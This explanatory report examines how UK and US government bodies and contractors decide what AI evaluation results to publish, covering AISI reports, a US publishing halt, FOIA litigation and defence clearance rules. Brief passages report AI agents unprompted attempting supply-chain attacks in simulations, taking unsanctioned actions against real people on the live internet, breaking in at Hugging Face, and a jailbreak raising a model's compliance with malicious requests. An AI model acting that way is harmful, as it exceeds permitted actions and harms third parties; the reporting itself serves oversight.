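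The institute has since published many more results under the models' names. Its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes reports from spring 2026 on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also inferred from the two sets of results that recent gains in cyber capability were not limited to one family of models, a conclusion made possible by naming the models.

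On 28 September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being told to. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's programs depend on. Astra carried out these attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models, according to the summary in UK AISI's list of posts. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software-security company Socket called the evaluation especially relevant to people who maintain open-source software.

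The institute has also published results that embarrassed it. UK AISI (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests that July had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. It attributed most to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The people affected might have gone public anyway, but that would not have forced the institute to give exact counts.

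Biology is still different, because as of late October 2026 no title or summary on the list of posts announces chemical or biological test results for a named general-purpose model. Two posts from that month concern biology, but one is about a safeguard for specialised protein models and the other is about whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. The difference fits the earlier argument that publication helps defenders more when they can fix the weakness. Software maintainers can respond to a warning about supply-chain attacks, but few readers could do much about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

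### Who can hold a report back?

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers and senior officials can delay its reports much as they can delay other departmental documents. Research directors at the institute review publications along with government experts. In May 2024, the institute was also setting up an external peer review panel.

Staff write, review and approve much of a report before they have the model, including the methods and the headline claims they expect to make. The AI Safety Institute compares this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to an analysis before they see the data. Drafting early makes it harder for staff to change the question after an awkward result, but outsiders can check whether they did only if they can see the draft.

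The institute also gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and restricts information to lists of named staff. This protects developers' secrets, but few colleagues then know enough to question a decision to withhold information.

The institute's national-security partners, which include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, can restrict a report because some of the information is theirs. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a government employee to make an unauthorised, damaging disclosure about security or intelligence. The partners also receive findings that the public does not. The institute's research agenda lists them, the rest of the UK government and the US government among those the institute informs, so a result missing from its website may still be affecting policy.

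Developers have influence because they don't have to cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes evaluations as voluntary and subject to company discretion, and the UK institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Besides the public version of a model, its testers ask for a version without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and technical discussions with the company's evaluators. Even without a contractual right to block publication, a developer that disliked a report could offer less next time.

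Whether a developer also has such a right depends on its agreement with the institute. The introductions to both joint reports state that the company received initial findings before release, but not whether it read the draft or could demand changes. The company could have had anything from a courtesy draft, sent only as notice, to a full right of approval. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol explained what OpenAI could block, and a similar sentence in the institute's reports would help readers judge them.

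The institute needs no such agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, it and the US centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed leading US closed models on cyber capabilities. The commercial pressure is much weaker in such cases because the developer cannot withdraw access, though a department might still worry about the diplomatic consequences of a report.

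### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds. The Act covers the institute's parent department, but not private companies such as OpenAI or nonprofits such as METR. The department must normally answer within 20 working days, and can refuse if an exemption applies. Some exemptions are absolute, but others are qualified, so the department must disclose the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

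| Exemption | What it could cover in an evaluation | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future publication and continuing research (sections 22 and 22A) | Results the institute already plans to publish, or research data whose early release would harm a continuing project | Qualified |
| Security bodies (section 23) | Anything supplied by, or relating to, bodies such as MI5 or GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre | Absolute |
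| National security (section 24) | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Qualified |
| International relations (section 27) | Confidential results from the US government | Qualified |
| Law enforcement and health and safety (sections 31 and 38) | Working attack prompts, or details that would put people in danger | Qualified |
| Information provided in confidence (section 41) | A developer's secrets, if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that it could sue over | Absolute |
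| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, or results likely to damage a company's business | Qualified |

The confidence exemption covers only information that the department obtained from someone else. A developer's description of its unreleased model clearly qualifies. It is less clear that a score the institute measured itself does, so to withhold one the department might have to rely on the commercial interests exemption and weigh the public interest. The commercial argument for secrecy should weaken once the model is on sale.

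When the department refuses to release information, it normally has to cite the exemption and explain why it applies. This could show whether the material is "proprietary", "sensitive" or "national security-related", categories that the 2024 rule groups together. But the department can sometimes refuse to confirm whether it holds the information. The Information Commissioner, who hears complaints about refusals, also accepts that an authority may cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives, so that the reader cannot tell whether an intelligence agency was involved.

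### The invented intrusion test

The institute's past practice suggests how it would treat the earlier example, in which a model completed a simulated network intrusion in 4 of 10 runs, but the institute has not committed to treating it that way.

| Part | Likely treatment | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | Publish | It published cyber conclusions in 2024 and 2026 |
| Score | Publish, probably averaged over many tasks | Both joint reports give success rates by difficulty |
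| Model's name | Publish once the model is public | Anonymous in May 2024, named in the joint reports and in 2026 |
| Method | Publish in outline | The joint reports describe the agents' tools and the scoring |
| Test items | Withhold if private, with perhaps a line of description | It kept 32 of its 47 cyber challenges private |
| Elicitation technique | Publish the general design, withhold prompts that defeat safeguards | "Known Attack #1" |
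| Transcripts | Withhold, with a short account of what the model did | The description of "My Place" |

The score might be hard to recognise after publication, because the main UK cyber figures in the joint reports use Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. The invented model would get full credit for the intrusion, as if it had succeeded in all ten. A much weaker model that succeeded in only 7% of runs would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of getting the same credit.

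Pass@10 is a suitable measure when an attacker can keep trying without consequences, but not when a single failed attempt would expose them. For its cyber tests on o1, the US institute published both the Pass@10 rate, 45%, and the average single-attempt success rate, 35%. Publishing both would reveal nothing about the simulated network or the prompts, so neither danger nor commercial secrecy is a good reason to omit one.

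If the same result of 4 out of 10 came from a test of help with a biological weapon, the precedents suggest the opposite for nearly every row of the table. The institute would probably tell the developer and its government partners the result, and the public might not learn that the test took place.

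## Why did the US government's AI testing centre stop publishing?

The US government has not publicly explained why its AI testing centre stopped publishing reports on models in June 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The centre is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK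 counterpart's budget.

### A short public record

The centre is a civilian body, and until June 2026 it could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Its two joint reports with the UK institute in late 2024 covered American models that developers had provided before release. It also reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. A September 2025 report named the DeepSeek models and compared them with American ones. The report was unlikely to meet objections in Washington because it reflected badly on a Chinese competitor. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

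Most of the centre's testing was already private when it stopped publishing in June. The centre said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Only a handful have a public report. The total doesn't show which models the centre tested or how many tests found something worrying.

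### From the May agreements to the June order

Under new agreements announced on 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test models before release. NIST noted that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, where an evaluator could, for example, test a model against a foreign intelligence service's hacking methods but not publish a description of the test.

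By 11 May the Department of Commerce had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters found an error message at the old link, which later redirected to the centre's own site, but could not establish why the announcement was removed. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. The article is also available from the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reuters checked the removal, but the explanation depends on the Journal's unnamed sources.

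On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up two arrangements for new models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, describes both. Section 3(a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the order does not designate as classified. Under it, a developer would ask the government whether its model is covered. If so, the government would have up to 30 days with the model before the developer gave it to any other organisation. Selected "trusted partners" could then have the model early.

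The order assigns the benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold. This moved an important decision about models to an intelligence agency, although the civilian centre was already testing them.

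The *Journal* reported the halt the following week. According to its sources, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre could continue testing models and working with other agencies. In the statement the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and described the president's AI plans as a whole-of-government effort, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

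Some officials told the *Journal* that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. They thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national-security memo published around the same time fits this account, because its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre. A struggle over control could also explain why the halt continued after the order's deadlines passed. OpenAI and other companies were urging the administration to preserve the centre's role, so the evidence does not suggest that developers caused the halt. No one quoted in the article claimed that officials were hiding a particular result.

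The centre made at least one exception to the halt in July, when it and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model discussed in the previous section. Officials may have been more willing to publish results for a foreign model that anyone could test. In November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The framework that stayed private

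The government was already restricting models before it finished the voluntary framework. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, this led to public access being suspended worldwide within 90 minutes. The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or how it chose them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review would have known about this, so the review may not have seemed entirely voluntary.

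On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details.

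Other unnamed sources, who had been briefed on White House meetings with the companies, described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs. If this is accurate, much of the document consists of ordinary security procedures, which a company could follow without knowing any of the benchmark's questions.

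The reports do not establish whether the benchmark was also ready. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that the benchmark appeared to miss its 1 August deadline, although the White House later said the framework was on time. Without a working benchmark, officials would have a lot of discretion under the framework over which models to review.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August, it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

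The request covered the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. It also covered the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities the government had launched in July under the same executive order. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when an organisation that mainly spreads information can show an urgent need to inform the public about government activity.

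On 1 September the group sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster processing before deciding the whole case. The group argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks, because companies kept releasing new models. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the liability protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE.

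The first records arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the government had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. The pages showed that the head of the science office and the US chief technology officer were involved, but little else.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the two sides also agreed, in a joint report to the court on 15 September, to narrow the request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority for both programmes.

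On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, but Bot Mutiny, a small news site, gives a fuller account of the letter and the accompanying "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

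| Record | Pages | Exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

These 60 pages seem to be separate from the 132 pages released in September, although the published descriptions do not rule out some overlap. The file that Marcus linked to was labelled as the science office's first production, whereas the October letter covered all four agencies and the narrower request. Some of the trusted-partner messages also date from after 15 September, so they could not have been in the earlier batch. The government released the 132 pages with heavy redactions and withheld the 60 pages completely.

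The records are secret, but the index shows that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, the government was telling companies which partners could have early access, so officials were making these decisions before the written rules were final. The only record listed on legal authority was a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. The index listed no GOLD EAGLE participation terms.

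### What the exemptions protect

The government relied on four of FOIA's nine exemptions. Unlike the UK's qualified exemptions, none of these four requires an agency to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In the October letter, the government claimed that none of the 60 pages contained such a part.

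Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national-security reasons. In the letter, the cyber office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's reported statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework afterwards. Agencies can classify a record after someone requests it, but under stricter rules. Companies had also seen the framework, and their staff would have needed security clearances if it was classified at the time.

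Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. It can overlap with Exemption 1. In a case summarised by the Justice Department (2025), the national intelligence office argued that it had properly classified its material (Exemption 1) and that a statute protected the same intelligence sources and methods (Exemption 3). For the AI records, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information on cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A framework that officials wrote to explain reviews to companies does not obviously fit that description.

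The government has a better argument under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. According to the index, officials drew up the trusted-partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A company could reasonably object to a competitor learning who its main customers were. But if the government chose partners from those lists, the companies' existing customers had an advantage over everyone else, and whether they had one was among the things Protect Democracy wanted to find out.

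Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government claimed it for presidential communications, advice before a decision and lawyers' advice. All three could plausibly apply to a draft executive order containing discussions with Justice Department lawyers. The government's claim is weaker for the finished framework, because the protection for advice before a decision ends when the advice becomes policy, and officials had shown the policy to companies. The government might still argue that the framework reveals confidential communications with the president.

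A judge can read the records privately and decide whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny found no such ruling in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November article.

### Should the benchmark and its rules be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions and answers secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the questions leaked, developers could train models on them. Intelligence staff would also be unlikely to test for a weakness that only they know about if they had to publish the test.

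A Semafor column about the framework made a different argument, that the review's main purpose was to give the government early knowledge of what new models could do. This knowledge could be strategically valuable for cyberattacks and for defence, so the government would have reason to keep it private. The column also suggested that the framework might contain little worth hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, that is a reason to publish the framework, because readers could then see how limited the review is.

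The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions, the detailed results and perhaps the exact threshold. An adversary would learn much less from the list of participating companies, the legal authority for the review or any procedure for appealing a decision. Similarly, the executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

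If the threshold is secret, nobody outside the process can check whether it is sensible. Officials could set it so low that it delays harmless models, or so high that it misses dangerous ones. Participating companies will presumably learn how their own models score, but smaller developers and academic researchers will not know what the threshold is. Hickok also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that outsiders can eventually review.

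Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Suppose the government reviews any model that completes at least 5 of 10 simulated intrusions, and two companies' models each have a true success rate of 50%. Each model has a 62% chance of reaching the threshold, so the chance that only one does is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47%. In that case, one company would face a 30-day delay and its rival wouldn't, purely by chance. A company would need to know the number of runs and the rule for success to tell favouritism from bad luck.

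Protect Democracy asked whether companies' relationships with Trump could lead to actual favouritism in decisions about models, citing press reports that he took a close interest in their donations to his political causes. The group offered no evidence that this had happened. The concern is still reasonable, because an official who favoured a donor would leave few public traces under the present arrangement.

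American AI companies could also lose business. On 3 August five Democratic senators warned that an unpredictable process might push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A foreign bank that builds its software on an American model would want to know what might cause it to lose access.

### Questions from Congress

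The senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy on restricting access to models within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their letter was more about access to models than about the centre's reports. According to the Associated Press, Congress also started asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its assessments.

Senator Mark Warner, one of the five, has proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. A statute would settle the question of legal authority, but a mandatory NSA review could be just as secret as a voluntary one unless Congress also required the agency to report on it.

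In September, signatories with differing views on AI argued in an open letter that the government should at least share the parameters of its reviews. TNW linked the growing pressure to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI's subsequent release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and the outside evaluators it invited had published detailed reports on the break-in within about six weeks, so the public knew more about how a private company's safeguards had failed than about how the government reviews models.

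The centre's independence became a further concern in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while supporters thought the change might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could test more models and still publish nothing. The centre also had no permanent leader. The White House had forced out one director in April within days of his appointment, his successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director.

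### The invented intrusion test under both sets of rules

Suppose the centre gets the same result, 4 successes in 10 runs, from a developer's closed, unreleased model. The table compares who would probably learn about it before and after June 2026. The second column is based on the centre's practice until then, and the third on the executive order and the reported halt.

| Reader | Before June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
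| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Learns the initial findings before release | Presumably learns how its model scored |
| Other federal agencies | Can take part in the test | Security agencies run the benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered |
| Trusted partners | No such group existed | May get the model early, but perhaps not the result |
| Congress | Can read the public report, if there is one | Has no guaranteed unclassified summary |
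| The public | Might get a report that names the model, as with OpenAI's o1 | Probably learns nothing from the centre |

Even before June, the public probably would not have seen the result, because the centre had published few of its 40 or more evaluations. But if the developer's agreement allowed it, staff could have published the score, the number of runs and an outline of the method. Since June, they reportedly cannot do so until someone outside the centre lifts the halt.

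The reported framework excludes open-weight models, so their developers would have no 30-day review. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the centre can sometimes still publish. Independent researchers could also download an open-weight model and run a similar test.

A journalist could request the closed model's result under FOIA. If the government had classified the result as part of the benchmark, it could withhold the score under Exemption 1. Otherwise, Exemption 4 might protect confidential details that the developer supplied, but it would be harder to apply to the score of "4 of 10", because the centre would have measured that itself.

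## What can researchers under government contract publish?

A researcher's freedom to publish under a government contract depends more on the contract than on the researcher's employer. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, can decide when to publish a donor-funded study of AI. If the US Department of Defense paid the same people for a similar study, RAND would normally need the department's permission to publish it.

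Sponsors can control publication because they set the terms before the work starts and often supply the information it depends on. Under the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), the office that sponsored the work decides who may receive the results, and only that office or a higher authority in the department can approve wider distribution. Contractors generally keep ownership of the intellectual property they develop, but owning a report does not give them the right to publish it.

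### Federally funded research and development centres

A US agency sponsors a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) to meet a long-term research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. A university, nonprofit or company runs the centre under contract. Federal procurement rules give FFRDCs unusual access to government data and to companies' confidential data. In return, FFRDCs must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor, but they have no similar duty to disclose their findings to the public.

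RAND has run several FFRDCs, including separate centres for the Army, the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, though RAND as a whole is not one. MITRE, another nonprofit, has run centres for the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and NIST. Two MITRE researchers doing similar work on AI security could therefore face different release rules if one has a defence sponsor and the other a civilian one. MITRE prints a public-release case number on documents that have passed its review.

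Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are also FFRDCs. They review their own unclassified reports before release. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. A laboratory scientist who writes difficult questions to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could therefore produce a classified document without copying anything from a secret source.

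### The disclosure clause

For defence contractors, the first restriction usually comes from a standard clause, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), also known by its number, DFARS 252.204-7000. The contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

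- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, an exemption that matters mostly to universities.

The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose. Subcontractors face a similar restriction and must apply through the main contractor. A small company that runs one test for RAND under a defence contract would therefore need approval from an official it may never have dealt with.

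The clause covers even information that nobody has classified or marked as sensitive, so in effect the government has a right of approval over the whole report. It contains no criteria for approval, no deadline for the contracting officer's answer and no right of appeal.

Not every defence contract contains the clause. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which took effect in February, requires contracting officers to include it when the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". The department revised these procurement rules again in July 2026. A researcher who wants to publish should look for the clause before signing, while the employer can still negotiate. One option is a separate contract for the part of the work that needs no sensitive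 information.

Contractors seem to make few formal requests. PRIA's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again*, an automated summary of a 2026 government notice, reports the department's estimate of 280 respondents and about 415 responses a year, each taking three hours. That is about one and a half requests per respondent. The figures do not include refusals, or researchers who never asked because they expected to be refused.

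### Who may receive the report

The sponsoring office also marks each technical document with a distribution statement, a lettered notice of who may receive it. The Department of Defense uses six:

| Statement | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- |
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
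| F | Only readers approved by the sponsoring office or a higher defence authority |

The office must also give a reason when it uses statements B to E. One permitted reason, "test and evaluation", covers the results of tests on commercial products if disclosure could unfairly help or harm the manufacturer. An office could use it to restrict a report that compares two companies' AI models, even if the report contains nothing dangerous.

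For this reason the office can choose statement B, E or F, but not C or D, which admit contractors as a group. Another contractor that tests AI models could not read the report without special permission, even though it might be best able to find a mistake. The same three statements apply to confidential business information.

A separate category covers non-public vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including military systems. A weakness in an ordinary chatbot would not obviously qualify, but the same weakness in a model that helps run a power station might. The office can share this information with contractors under statement C or D.

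These rules also include ways to avoid excessive secrecy. Where possible, authors should put classified or controlled technical information in a removable annex, because the most restrictive part of a document otherwise determines who may read all of it. Authors should also write titles and abstracts for the widest permitted audience. Sponsoring offices must have a procedure for reviewing their active documents and releasing more when conditions allow.

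The department also may not use a distribution statement to withhold information from Congress, or from another government agency that needs it for official purposes. However, officials can ask for a report only if they know it exists.

### Security and policy review

A document needs distribution statement A before it can be released to the public, which it normally gets only by passing a review. The Department of Defense's Instruction 5230.09, *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), requires a review of official information about military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department. Some contractor disclosures fall under separate security rules instead, but technical data developed under contract can still need clearance under a companion instruction, *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014).

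That instruction lists computer security, cyberspace and defence against chemical and biological threats among the subjects that may be "militarily critical". It also requires clearance for official information that could become an item of national or international interest. Many dangerous-capability evaluations done for the department would meet at least one of these conditions. The procedure has five main steps:

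1. The sponsoring office checks the text for classified or controlled information. It must also consider whether harmless facts would reveal a secret when a reader combines them with public data, and whether the text reflects the organisation's policy position.
2. An authorised government official signs the request form. Contractors may not sign it, so a researcher cannot start this review without the sponsor's support.
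3. The office sends the complete, final text to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. An outline or a set of slides won't do as a substitute. An abstract published early needs its own clearance, and the full paper still has to be cleared afterwards.
4. The review office looks for protected information and for conflicts with government policy, and consults other agencies if necessary.
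5. It clears the text, clears it with optional recommendations, clears it with binding amendments or refuses to clear it.

Reviewers write binding amendments in red and put red brackets around passages the author must delete. They offer replacement wording when they can, and occasionally require the author to add a passage. The clearance is void unless the author accepts all the binding changes. An author who thinks a deletion makes a result misleading must therefore win an appeal, find wording the reviewers will accept, or leave the report unpublished.

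The office asks for speeches at least 5 working days before the event. It asks for ordinary papers and articles 10 working days before the author needs them, technical papers 15, and books 30. These are minimums, and the office does not promise to finish within them. Papers that are complex or that other agencies must read can take longer. The office can return a document unread if the sponsor has not allowed enough time.

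The requester has 60 days to appeal an amendment or refusal in writing, and must explain why the Department of Defense should release the information. The Director of Administration and Management, a senior Pentagon official, makes the final decision. The department promises to resolve appeals "as quickly as possible", but sets no deadline. Because a government official has to sign the original request, a contractor will probably also need that official's help to appeal.

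The policy part of the review is harder to justify than the security part. Releasing a classified fact is dangerous whatever the report concludes, but a report may conflict with policy simply because the researcher disagrees with that policy. Staff and students at the Department of Defense's own schools and universities can get clearance for work that criticises official policy if they describe the policy accurately, disclose no protected information and do not jeopardise the department's interests. The instruction does not explicitly extend this protection to contractors, although reviewers can clear a report with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

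Former employees and contractors must still submit writing covered by their non-disclosure agreements for review. The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024), a memorandum on writing by current and former personnel, still referred to both review instructions.

### RAND's sponsored and donor-funded work

RAND has its own quality review, which is separate from government clearance. Reviewers who did not work on a project judge whether its methods are sound and its evidence supports its conclusions. RAND says it is committed to publishing its findings openly, naming its funders and protecting its researchers' independence, though it also produces classified work. This commitment cannot override a sponsor's legal power to restrict a document, so a defence-funded study might pass RAND's quality review and still never be published.

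Two RAND reports on AI show the difference a funder makes. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Danielle Tarraf and colleagues, assessed how prepared the department was to use AI. The department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored the study after Congress called for one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, tested whether language models helped teams plan a hypothetical biological attack. RAND paid for that study with donations and operating income.

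| | 2019 defence report | 2024 biological study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder | A defence office | Donors and RAND's own income |
| Review | RAND's quality review, and approval for public release | RAND's quality review, with no government client to approve release |
| Withheld from the public text | The names of the officials interviewed | The names of the two language models tested |

In the defence report, Tarraf and colleagues found that the department had not given its AI centre the visibility, authority or resources it needed. The report's publication is some evidence that defence clearance does not suppress all criticism. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the centre sponsored the report and stood to gain from a recommendation that it should have more power. Publication of a finding that the centre itself had wasted money would have been stronger evidence.

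In the biological study, some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the teams' plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. RAND could publish this reassuring result without a sponsor's permission, but it still left out the models' names, so readers couldn't tell which products the result applied to. The UK institute's colour-coded results that year had a similar limitation. Researchers who don't need a sponsor's permission can decide for themselves what to withhold, and they may still withhold a lot.

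The comparison is limited because the 2019 report assessed an organisation and contained no dangerous test questions that needed protecting. A defence-funded version of the biological study would probably have withheld much more.

RAND's donor-funded researchers also cannot publish everything that the organisation knows. Colleagues who learn something under a defence contract containing the disclosure clause may discuss it within RAND, subject to any other restrictions. But including it in a donor-funded report would release it outside the organisation, which requires approval. Without approval, the researchers have to obtain the information independently or leave it out.

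### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

Commissioned work can also be published without becoming government policy. In 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. *TIME* reported that the federal contract was worth $250,000. The company spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of leading AI companies.

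Gladstone released the report through its own website in March 2024, under the title *Defense in Depth: An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*. The first page carried a disclaimer that the contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views.

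The disclaimer let Gladstone recommend drastic measures, such as legal limits on the computing power used to train models, without the department having to defend them. Gladstone also urged officials to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Some headlines nevertheless described the document as a government report, which gave the proposals more authority than the department had given them.

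The disclaimer does not show whether the State Department read the final text, asked for cuts or had a right to stop publication. Defence reviewers can attach a very similar disclaimer to a text they have examined line by line, so a disclaimer does not prove that an author wrote without supervision.

### Grants from the UK institute

Grants usually leave researchers freer to publish than contracts do, because the funder is supporting a project instead of buying a report for its own use. The UK AI Security Institute has funded outside work through grants, including a programme on the wider social risks of AI launched in 2024 with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body.

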